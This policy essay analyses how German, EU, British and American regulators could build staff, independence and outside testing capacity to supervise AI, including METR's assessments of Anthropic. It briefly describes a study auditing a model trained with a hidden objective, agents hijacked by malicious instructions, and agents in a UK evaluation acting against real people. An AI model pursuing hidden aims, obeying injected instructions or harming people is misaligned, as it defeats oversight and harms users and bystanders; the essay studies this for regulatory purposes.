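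Wheeler's career shows why the stricter test is useful. He had led the cable and wireless industries' trade associations before he chaired the FCC, but as chairman he pushed through the 2015 broadband rules against fierce opposition from those industries. Anyone judging by his CV would have wrongly expected a friendly regulator.

In the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty connected capture to competence. When a subject is very complex, the regulator needs the industry's knowledge to do its job, and the industry can influence decisions without bribery by choosing what to explain. An AI regulator that cannot repeat a developer's tests has to take much of the developer's account on trust, even if the law makes the regulator independent.

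Blinn (2026) raised a similar concern in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, written for the federation of German consumer organisations. He objected that the bill built in regular contact between the authority and companies, for instance in the sandbox, but gave civil society, trade unions and researchers no equally firm channel. He asked for an independent advisory board with a right to information. The enacted law still has only a general duty to involve such groups appropriately and regularly. Blinn noted that one hearing a year might satisfy the same wording in the bill. Officials will probably hear much more from companies than from the people whose job applications an AI system has rejected, though this is not capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss.

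### Independence from the government

A regulator can also be too close to ministers. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in an energy case involving the Bundesnetzagentur. EU directives gave national energy regulators the exclusive power to set or approve electricity and gas network charges, or the methods for calculating them. But German law let the federal government prescribe much of the method by regulation, and the Bundesnetzagentur had to follow those rules.

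The European Commission sued, and on 2 September 2021 the Court ruled in case C-718/18 that Germany had broken EU law. Germany had argued that in a democracy an authority must answer to parliament through a minister. The Court replied that democracy also allows authorities outside the ministerial hierarchy, as long as parliament keeps some influence over them. In 2023 the Bundestag changed the energy law so that the agency could determine the methods itself.

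The case concerned only the Bundesnetzagentur's freedom, not the ability of its staff, who had been calculating network charges for years. The agency doesn't necessarily have the same freedom over AI, because the energy directives spelled out the regulator's exclusive powers, while Article 70 of the AI Act only requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias.

*Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), by the legal scholar Jonas Botta, supports the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur but warns that independence could prove to be the weak point of the German arrangement. Scholars disagree about whether Article 70 demands complete independence. The Act sets a special rule for police, border and court systems, which suggests that a lower standard applies elsewhere, but the Court's earlier judgments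 point towards one high standard for all. The German law does not free the agency from instructions on most AI systems. The Bundesregierung wrote in its bill that this part of the agency works under the digital ministry's *Fachaufsicht*, supervision that covers the substance of decisions as well as their legality.

Botta did not want to make every authority completely independent, because voters need some way to control what officials do. He recommended that Germany ask for a clarification of Article 70 in the Digital Omnibus negotiations. A ministry can restrain an agency even without giving it instructions. According to Blinn, the number of AI posts planned for the Bundesnetzagentur fell from 129 to 43.

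### The independent AI chamber

The independent chamber for sensitive police, border and court systems, often called UKIM, consists of the Bundesnetzagentur's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by majority and may neither seek nor accept instructions. When staff work for the chamber, they answer only to its members. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

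Kilian welcomed this design, which resembles the ruling chambers where the agency already decides regulatory cases. The design gives the sensitive work some protection without the cost of a new authority, and the chamber can use the agency's existing staff.

Other witnesses doubted that the protection was real. *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, pointed out that the federal government makes the final decision on who becomes president or vice-president. The same government runs the federal police, whose AI the chamber supervises. The Bundestag, by contrast, elects the federal data protection commissioner, who has a separate budget.

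Sombetzki also raised the issue of competence. The agency's three leaders divide its work among themselves, and one vice-president was responsible only for energy. If the chamber has to decide whether a facial recognition system is accurate enough for a border crossing, a third of the votes may belong to someone whose other work is all on energy.

The AI Act requires the supervisor for these uses to be a data protection authority or a body designated under the same conditions. Botta concluded that the chamber failed this test because it looks more like a department of the Bundesnetzagentur than a separate authority. Even as a separate authority, it would lack its own budget, and the law doesn't require its members to know data protection law. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) records that the Bundesrat, which represents the state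 governments, also warned that the EU might bring infringement proceedings. Parliament passed the provisions on the chamber unchanged, so these objections to the bill also apply to the law.

The clause on tax authorities is harder to defend. The Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement to act and loses the case to the ministry if it doesn't get that agreement in time, so the ministry can take over a case by not answering. The ministry would then be judging the federal tax administration, which it is in charge of. The final text in the Bundesgesetzblatt extended the requirement for the ministry's agreement to the pension institution for public employees. The Bundesnetzagentur's staff cannot overcome this clause by learning more about AI.

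### American commissioners after Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, Congress usually made an agency independent by giving it several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without such a cause, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 in his favour and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

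According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people exercising it. An agency exercises executive power when it writes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them, or sues them in federal court. The ruling formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but dozens of commissions have similar protections against removal that now look precarious. One is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity and gas trade between states.

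The same reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI commission with power over companies, whether Congress created a new agency or gave the job to an existing utility regulator. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

Congress still has some weaker tools. It can require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service noted that such rules could stop an agency from acting quickly, or from acting at all. This would be a serious problem for an AI regulator, because a dangerous model could be in public use long before the Senate had confirmed enough commissioners to act.

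The ruling could eventually affect competence too. The Court left open whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service saw possible consequences for civil service protection. If a president could dismiss the head of a testing team over an unwelcome result, good evaluators would have another reason to work elsewhere.

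### Would a new agency do better?

A new agency also starts with no staff and would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else. It can offer jobs in which AI is the main business, with colleagues who do the same work. This might attract people who would not want to join an energy regulator, but a separate AI division within that regulator could offer much of this too.

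A specialist agency may also be captured sooner. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency with a single industry is easier to capture than one with several, because it hears mainly from one set of interests. The Bundesnetzagentur deals with hundreds of network operators, and with generators and phone companies whose interests are often opposed to the operators'. A regulator for the most advanced models would deal with a handful of very large developers. It would depend on them for access to models before release and probably for many of its recruits, and its staff would have good reason to consider working for them later.

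AI developers do have rivals and customers who may complain loudly about them, and a law that guarantees access would reduce the agency's dependence on developers. But Wheeler's proposal to let companies help draft their own codes would increase that dependence. A new agency's best technical staff would spend their days negotiating with the industry's best, quite possibly their former colleagues.

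The arguments about competence are therefore reasons to have specialist leaders and staff, and an existing regulator can have them too. The independence problems come from statutes and, in America, from the Constitution, so a new agency would have the same problems unless legislators wrote better terms for it. German law already contains part of a remedy. Sombetzki noted that the head of the office coordinating digital services supervision, which is also inside the Bundesnetzagentur, must by law have qualifications, experience and expertise in that field. The Bundestag could require the same of the AI chamber's members, give the chamber its own budget and repeal the finance ministry's clause without founding a new agency.

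## The case for leaving technical evaluation to other bodies

Extending the Bundesnetzagentur and founding a new agency both put the AI specialists inside the regulator. A third option is to leave the testing of models to other organisations. The regulator then needs legal authority over companies, and staff who know enough to commission expert work, read it and act on it. Utility regulators already work this way in their own fields. When a grid company says it needs a new line, the regulator may pay engineering consultants to check the claim, and its own officials then decide how much of the cost customers should pay.

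Germany has partly accepted this answer. The federal government admitted in its bill that the Bundesnetzagentur's competence centre needs outside experts because its own staff lack specialisation. The bill's cost table allows the centre 6,400 hours of senior officials' time a year, about four full-time posts, and lists no separate sum for the experts under that heading.

The outside body can be a public testing institute, a pool of experts shared by several authorities, or a private organisation with a state licence. The choice affects who selects the tests, who pays for them and who sees the results. It also affects how a finding becomes an order that a company must obey, and most of these arrangements are weakest at that step.

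### Public testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs developers' money, but both rely on developers' goodwill because they test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. CAISI, then under an earlier name, signed its first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

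An institute doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

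Ministers set the institutes' priorities, although staff design the tests. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI got its present name that June, with instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The Bundesnetzagentur will have to decide cases such as whether a hiring tool discriminates against women, and it would get little help with them from either body.

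The institute usually shares its results with the developer before release, so that the developer can fix problems, and it chooses what to publish. Its findings are not binding. After the British institute concluded that two OpenAI models deserved the company's own "Critical" rating for hacking ability, OpenAI was still free to decide how to respond.

Parliament could change this by giving a regulator power over advanced models and letting it rely on the institute's reports. The regulator would then have to defend those reports in court, probably with the institute's staff as witnesses. But a developer that now shares an unreleased model voluntarily may stop if the results can lead to a fine, so the law would also have to make access compulsory.

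### The EU's shared experts

The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts. The European Commission selects them for their technical knowledge, and they must be independent of AI providers. Rules from 2025 allow up to 60 members. The panel mainly helps the AI Office with general-purpose models, for example by advising on test methods.

The panel has a clearer route to an order than the institutes do, because the law sets out what can follow from its experts' findings. If panel members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a formal warning, called a "qualified alert" under the Act. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model, and may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission, rather than the experts, decides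 whether to require the developer to reduce the risk.

National authorities can also consult the experts. Under the German bill, the authorities that license private testers and most of the country's AI supervisors could call on panel members. The Commission may charge member states a fee. The authority chooses the question and makes the decision in its own name, so if the company appeals, the authority's officials have to explain advice they lacked the expertise to write themselves.

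A panel whose members have other jobs and no laboratory could review a company's testing, but it couldn't build a cyber range. For example, a member could tell the Bundesnetzagentur in a few days whether a facial recognition company had tested its product on a sensible range of faces. The Act also provides for EU testing facilities that can run tests for national authorities, which would cover some of the work the panel couldn't do.

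Germany has also planned a pool of AI expertise for its security agencies. ZITiS, the federal office that develops technology for them, is to run an advisory unit on AI systems, with eight posts and €850,000 for equipment such as powerful workstations. The unit would advise during trials and tests. It would have about twice as many posts as the bill's estimate implies for the centre that is supposed to help every AI supervisor in the country.

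### Private assessors under a public licence

A third-party assessor is a private or non-profit body that tests or certifies a product on behalf of a regulator or a company. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market of them in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. These regulators would choose the tests, write the detailed rules, and compete to find cheaper or better methods. AI companies would have to obey them because no company could operate legally without hiring a licensed regulator. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

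A government that licenses assessors and judges them by outcomes needs much less technical knowledge, because it does not have to understand every method they use. This could work well for self-driving cars, since police and insurers already count crashes, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an assessor overlooks a danger that has a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. There is about a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe will happen within ten years, in which case the government would have no reason to take away the assessor's licence.

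American state legislators have proposed a milder form. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Later bills in other states call such bodies independent verification organisations. Under the original Californian plan, certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers more protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The assessor could have refused or withdrawn a certificate but could not have ordered a model off the market, so the courts would have done most of the enforcing. If an assessor had certified a dangerous model by mistake, the people it harmed would have found it harder to win compensation.

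The EU has long experience with licensed private assessors, which it calls notified bodies. Manufacturers of medical devices, for example, choose a notified body and pay it to check their products or their quality controls. One of the worst failures involved the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and in that time never examined its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The French authorities established the fraud in 2010.

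TÜV Rheinland had engineers who could have recognised the wrong silicone, but its inspectors looked at what the company had prepared for them. An AI developer that knows which tests an assessor will run, and when, could prepare in much the same way.

The AI Act has notified bodies assess some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones. But if a biometric system intended for police or immigration authorities needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority must act as the notified body. Even a regulator that prefers to leave testing to others may therefore have to take responsibility for some of it.

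### What happened when Anthropic let METR in

The American non-profit METR is unlicensed, but it does roughly what a licensed assessor of advanced models would do. In late 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

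METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. Much of the published case rests on an index that combines benchmark scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and alternative versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider who saw only these figures could reasonably doubt that much had changed.

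METR had seen more evidence than these figures, but it could not publish most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and did so for a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broad conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

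A smaller episode shows what a reader gains from the unredacted text. In August Anthropic said in a published risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

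Nobody, however skilled, could have worked that out from the public version. With the private version, an official at the level of understanding could have noticed, without a computing cluster or a new test, that "not yet by a factor of 2" described a number very close to 2.

### What legal power would change

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss those supervisors for asking awkward questions. METR, however, was at Anthropic by invitation, and Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

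A regulator with the legal power to demand evidence would decide what it needs, and the company would have to provide it. The AI Office already has such a power over general-purpose models, and a developer that supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to three per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office could send in a team much like METR's, but the company could not decide what the team told the regulator. A developer might still dispute whether the Act covers models it has built but not released.

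The public might not learn more, because officials also have to protect trade secrets. But the people deciding on a remedy would have read the evidence, and a court could read it too if the company appealed. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress would then have the documents but would need someone to interpret them.

That last difficulty would remain under any law. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. The power to demand documents is of limited use to an agency whose staff cannot follow an argument about how to interpret them.

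### Can an agency judge work it could not do?

Many institutions make decisions that depend on technical evaluations by others. Judges rule on medical negligence without being able to perform surgery. They mostly assess whether an expert's reasoning is coherent and whether another expert can find a flaw in it, and much bad AI evidence fails on those grounds alone.

An earlier METR review examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the lack of detail in its answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". A utility regulator's economists could have caught most of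 these problems, since companies send them flawed surveys too.

METR said that if it had had only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. An agency with only the report and nobody to run tests would have had to treat the conclusion as unproven.

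Whether a regulator can act on a finding of "not proven" depends on the law. The FDA can refuse a medicine if the company has failed to make its case. The EU's rules for general-purpose models require no approval before release, so the Commission needs positive evidence of a breach or a serious risk before it can order a change. Relying on outside testers is therefore safer under a licensing law than under one that leaves the regulator to find problems after release.

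The agency also has to know whether its testers are competent. It could give the same model to two assessors working separately and ask them to explain any difference in their findings. It could also test assessors on a model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal parameters or training data, failed.

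A licensing authority could test assessors by asking them to find a flaw planted in a model. It would not need to be better at the work than they are, because it would already know what the flaw was. Building the flawed model would still require design-level skill, and a public testing institute would be the obvious body to do it. The test would at least screen out assessors who missed the planted flaw, though passing would not guarantee that an assessor could find flaws that had not been planted.

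### Too few assessors, or too many?

The strongest practical argument for leaving testing to outside bodies is that few people can do it. Assuming a 40-hour week, METR's work at Anthropic took perhaps 1,100 hours, about a sixth of the competence centre's working hours in a year, and the people who did it had already spent years on the subject. If each of the EU's 27 member states tried to build such a team, most would fail, and developers would have to explain the same systems 27 times. Testing can also be dangerous, as the British institute found in August when AI agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people. More agencies running such tests would mean more chances for that to happen.

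A team that works with several companies also learns things that a regulator of only one company would not. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with the UK AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to the US standards agency's AI consortium.

The same list is also the best argument against relying on these bodies. If a British institute, a European regulator and an American developer all consult METR, their conclusions may agree because they share its methods and repeat its mistakes. An agency that wants to check those conclusions should use evaluators who did not contribute to them.

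Independence is another problem, because in a field this small the people most able to judge a developer's work are likely to know the people who did it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

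The developer can also influence the work in less personal ways. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the agreement was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a small number of its own tests over ten working days. A regulator that used this summary would have relied on METR's judgement of results that came mostly from Anthropic.

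Evaluators' access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. The company said that evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially. It also said it was working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, though the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. The same article reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

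Refusing payment, as METR does, removes one conflict of interest, but an industry of licensed assessors could not operate without being paid. If developers choose and pay their own assessors, lenient assessors will probably attract more clients. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a sensible way to avoid this problem. It can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, whom the law calls a skilled person. It can appoint the expert itself and bill the firm, and the report goes to the authority.

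Utility regulators could run such a scheme for AI without much difficulty. Many already charge the industries they oversee for the cost of supervision, and they know how to hire consultants and question their reports. They would still need a few staff who can tell a good evaluator from one who only sounds convincing, because the regulator would now choose the evaluator and the developer would quickly point out a bad choice.

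## Whether regulators can hire and keep AI specialists

Even a regulator that outsources all its testing must employ people who can judge the testers, so all three answers to the question of competence depend on recruitment. Germany's figures show how many people its government thought the job needed, but much less about what those people will be able to do.

### What the 43 German posts are for

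The bill of March 2026 gave the Bundesnetzagentur 43 posts for its work under the AI Act. Of these, 33.2 are for specialist tasks and 9.8 for support such as personnel management, IT, procurement and press work. In June, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann et al., 2026), a report by the Bundestag's budget committee, put the total at 45. The two extra posts cover duties that the digital committee added, including the register of AI in critical infrastructure, a joint committee of federal and state authorities, and the supervision of certain insurance and investment brokers.

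The German government classified the specialist posts by civil service grade, not by profession. In the March version of the costing, 23 of the 33.2 posts belong to the highest career group, which normally requires a master's degree. A lawyer or a machine learning engineer could fill any of them, and the costing does not specify how many of each the agency should hire.

The bill estimates the time each task will take in minutes per year. A working year of 1,600 hours fits its figures, so the conversion is

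posts = minutes per year ÷ 60 ÷ 1,600

Market surveillance takes 1,708,800 minutes, which is 28,480 hours or 17.8 posts. The coordination and competence centre takes 384,000 minutes, which is 6,400 hours or 4 posts. The same sum for all of the agency's tasks gives the following:

| Task of the Bundesnetzagentur | Minutes a year | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 1,708,800 | 17.80 |
| Complaints office | 552,960 | 5.76 |
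| Approving tests of high-risk systems under real conditions | 552,000 | 5.75 |
| Coordination and competence centre | 384,000 | 4.00 |
| Sandbox | 319,680 | 3.33 |
| Advice, training and events for companies | 184,320 | 1.92 |
| Single point of contact for the EU | 168,000 | 1.75 |
| Fines | 159,360 | 1.66 |
| Licensing private testers | 96,000 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4,125,120 | 42.97 |

The total matches the 43 posts that include support staff, so the 17.8 posts for market surveillance seem to include some of the agency's press officers and IT managers. If support staff make up the same share of each task's posts, about 14 people will do market surveillance and three will work in the competence centre.

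These numbers are small compared with other authorities' estimates. BaFin, which supervises AI only in finance, expects to spend 1,879,980 minutes a year on market surveillance, or about 19.6 posts. That is more than the Bundesnetzagentur expects to spend as the default supervisor for the rest of the private sector. The states together expect to spend 16.5 million minutes, or about 172 posts, a figure the government extrapolated from a survey covering roughly three-quarters of their market surveillance.

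The states' figure is awkward for the government, which had argued that Germany should concentrate its few AI specialists in one place. But about 86 per cent of the work is for staff below the highest career group, and much of it will go to inspectors who already check machinery or electrical appliances, so the states are not planning to hire 172 AI engineers. Those inspectors will need to learn something about AI, and the three or four people in the competence centre will have to help teach them.

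### How far to trust the estimate

The authorities found it hard to estimate their workload because they had no comparable earlier task. Many entered a whole year's work as a single case, since cases would differ so much that an estimate for a "typical" one would have been falsely precise. The Normenkontrollrat, an independent council that checks the cost estimates in German bills, accepted the method but called the uncertainty particularly large. It wanted the Federal Statistical Office to measure the actual workload soon after the law took effect.

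Kilian thought the government should have started by estimating how many high-risk systems are on the market and how long each case takes, then worked out how many staff it needed. He wrote that surveys suggest between 20 and 40 per cent of the AI systems in companies could count as high-risk.

The percentage warrants some caution. Two of Kilian's three sources date from 2022 and 2023, before the EU adopted the final text of the Act, and one of those two is a survey by his own association. The percentage also counts systems in use, while a market surveillance authority deals mainly with products. If 500 companies use the same hiring tool, the agency has one tool to examine. The agency also doesn't have to examine every product, because market surveillance works by sampling and following up complaints.

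His method is still the right one. As a rough version of it, suppose a thorough examination of one high-risk system takes 200 hours, or five weeks for one person. The 28,480 hours for market surveillance would then cover about 140 systems a year, if the staff did nothing else. That might be plenty for a sampling programme, or far too few if a popular product had several faults and the provider contested every finding.

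Kilian asked for a mechanism that would add staff automatically as the market grows, without new budget negotiations. The government preferred to review the arrangement within three years. According to the bill, the European Commission must also assess national authorities' funding, technology and staff by August 2028. By then the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will have applied for eight months.

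Including a post in a bill also does not fill it, and the government left the details to the budget negotiations of the following years. In August 2026 Moraht reported that the gap between the posts in the agency's services and platforms area and the calculated need had become huge. The agency had taken on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in 2024, and the AI Act and the Data Act in 2026, with a law on political advertising to follow soon. If the freeze on new posts covers the AI work, the dispute over whether Germany needs 43 or 45 people does not matter for now.

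### What Germany would pay them

The bill sets aside €3,678,000 a year for the direct staff costs of the 33.2 specialist posts, or about €111,000 per post. The committee's figures, €3,889,000 for 35.2 posts, give almost the same average. That average is the state's cost per employee, so the salary is lower. It also covers three career groups, and an experienced engineer in the highest group would cost more.

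In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000 a year, excluding equity. No German authority will match that, but the Bundesnetzagentur doesn't have to for most of its work, which requires people who can tell whether a company tested its hiring tool properly. A machine learning engineer at an ordinary German company might earn €70,000 to €100,000, which is close enough to public-sector pay that job security and a pension can make a difference.

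The difficulty is in hiring and keeping the few people who could repeat a demanding evaluation or design a new one, because a pay scale based on grade and years of service makes it hard to pay them for their skill. The extra money needed is small. Paying five engineers €60,000 a year more than the average would cost €300,000, less than five per cent of the €6.3 million that the bill provides for the agency's yearly non-staff running costs.

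Most of that €6.3 million goes on IT systems, AI training and networking. The sandbox gets €2.2 million, which includes no technical infrastructure, so an engineer who joins its team will mostly explain rules. Someone who wants to test models would have little reason to choose that over a better-paid job.

### Engineers and economists at the FCC

The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, has a longer record of trying to keep technical staff. According to *FCC Management*, a December 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the number of engineers at the FCC fell from 310 to 280 between 2003 and 2008, and the number of economists fell from 63 to 54. The whole agency shrank at about the same rate, from roughly 2,000 people to 1,800, so engineers and economists kept their share of the staff. But the FCC needed them more than before, because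 wireless devices were spreading quickly and telecoms companies were merging.

The number of engineers at the FCC rose slightly after reaching its lowest point, 268, in 2006, but the agency was still losing experience. Of the 53 engineers it hired in 2007 and 2008, 43 were at entry level, while 30 engineers retired in the same two years. People GAO interviewed said that recent graduates sometimes had little understanding of how a policy affects the industry. As the agency's bureaus lost experienced engineers, more of the work moved to its central engineering office.

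The FCC did worse with economists, hiring none in those two years, although it expected 67 per cent of its supervisory economists and 56 per cent of the others to be eligible to retire by 2011. One reason was uncompetitive pay. Another was that, for at least four years running, the office in charge of strategic planning had not received its hiring money in time for the American Economic Association's annual meeting, where new economists look for jobs. By the time the money came, the best candidates could already have accepted other offers.

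GAO could not establish how much the losses had damaged the FCC's work. In a 2008 government-wide survey, 24 per cent of FCC staff disagreed that their unit's skill level had improved over the past year, compared with 17 per cent elsewhere. Yet 75 per cent said the workforce had the knowledge and skills it needed, about the same as in other agencies.

Then Congress ordered a national broadband plan in February 2009, and the FCC was able to hire. It was allowed to skip the usual competitive procedure for some posts, and it also used temporary consultants, students and staff on loan from other agencies. A year later, the FCC (2010) reported in its budget request that it had brought in close to 54 data experts, statisticians, economists and other specialists with skills it had lacked. It had employed about that many economists in total in 2008.

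This is encouraging for any regulator with a new AI mandate, but the FCC was hiring under unusual conditions. It had a definite task, a deadline, extra money and special hiring powers, and the recession of 2009 had made government jobs more attractive than they are to AI engineers now. The FCC also needed many of these people only until the plan was finished, whereas an AI supervisor has to keep its specialists for years.

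The FCC kept shrinking, to roughly 1,450 staff by 2020. In 2018 it moved most of its economists into one new office. Until then they had worked in different parts of the agency, often under supervisors from other professions. The move probably improved their work more than a few extra positions would have, because economists could now review each other's analysis.

In 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring and offered most civilian employees several months' pay if they agreed to resign. Such an offer appeals most to people who can easily find another job. At a telecoms regulator these are likely to include the good engineers, so the agency can lose a larger share of its skills than of its staff.

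### Paying above the normal scale

Congress tried a more direct remedy at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) with a December 2020 law that lets the chairman set pay for scientific, technical, engineering and mathematical staff outside the normal civil service scales. The chairman must first publicly certify that existing pay is too low to attract or keep the people the commission needs. Each certification applies to a particular category of staff, sets a maximum salary and lasts five years.

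The law lets FERC's chairman raise pay for scarce engineers without raising it for everyone. It is a useful precedent because FERC is a utility regulator and did not have to become a different kind of agency to get this power. It is hard to say whether the power has improved FERC's workforce. A fair test would compare how many engineers left, and how good their replacements were, with what would have happened under the old pay scales. The hiring freeze and resignation offers of 2025 make that comparison even harder because they worked against recruitment and retention.

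The UK AI Security Institute does something similar. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the bottom of that range, about £36,000 was ordinary civil service salary, and a "technical talent allowance" made up the rest. The institute had more than 100 technical staff and around £66 million (roughly €75 million) a year. The Bundesnetzagentur's entire AI budget for 2026 under the March bill was €13.5 million.

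Even £145,000 is far below what a leading developer pays. But the institute can offer work that few other employers have, such as testing unreleased models and building tests like the Zero Energy cyber range. People at the FCC told GAO that an agency attracts professionals partly by using their expertise, and that the FCC had sometimes failed to do so. A regulator that hires a good evaluator to read compliance files will probably lose her, however large her allowance.

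The American testing body, CAISI, is more constrained. The general federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. Its first director left in February 2025, before the institute was renamed CAISI. Departures hurt a small team more, because one person may be the only one who knows how a particular test works.

The EU AI Office is often limited by how long it can employ specialists. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials, and its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began in August 2026. Many of its technology specialists were recruited as contract agents, whose contracts can total no more than six years. Somebody who joined in 2024 would have to leave by 2030 or find another kind of post in the EU institutions. The office will then lose people who know several generations of models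 and how each developer argues its case, and developers will want to hire them.

These bodies do different jobs, so their sizes do not show how many people the Bundesnetzagentur should have. But the British figures give an idea of how much it costs to have competence at the level of designing, and no utility regulator with AI duties spends close to that amount.

### Borrowing people

Secondments, in which one organisation lends its staff to another for a fixed period, are cheaper than competing on salary. An engineer from a university or a public testing institute could spend a year or two at the regulator without giving up a career elsewhere. The regulator could also lend out its own staff. An official who spent six months with an evaluation team at the AI Office would return knowing what a good test report looks like and which questions are hardest for testers to answer.

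Small teams limit how much regulators can use secondments. If the Bundesnetzagentur has 14 people for market surveillance, sending two of them away reduces its capacity by a seventh. Experts seconded to a regulator also eventually leave, and Article 70 of the AI Act requires permanently available staff, so secondments can supplement a core team but not replace it.

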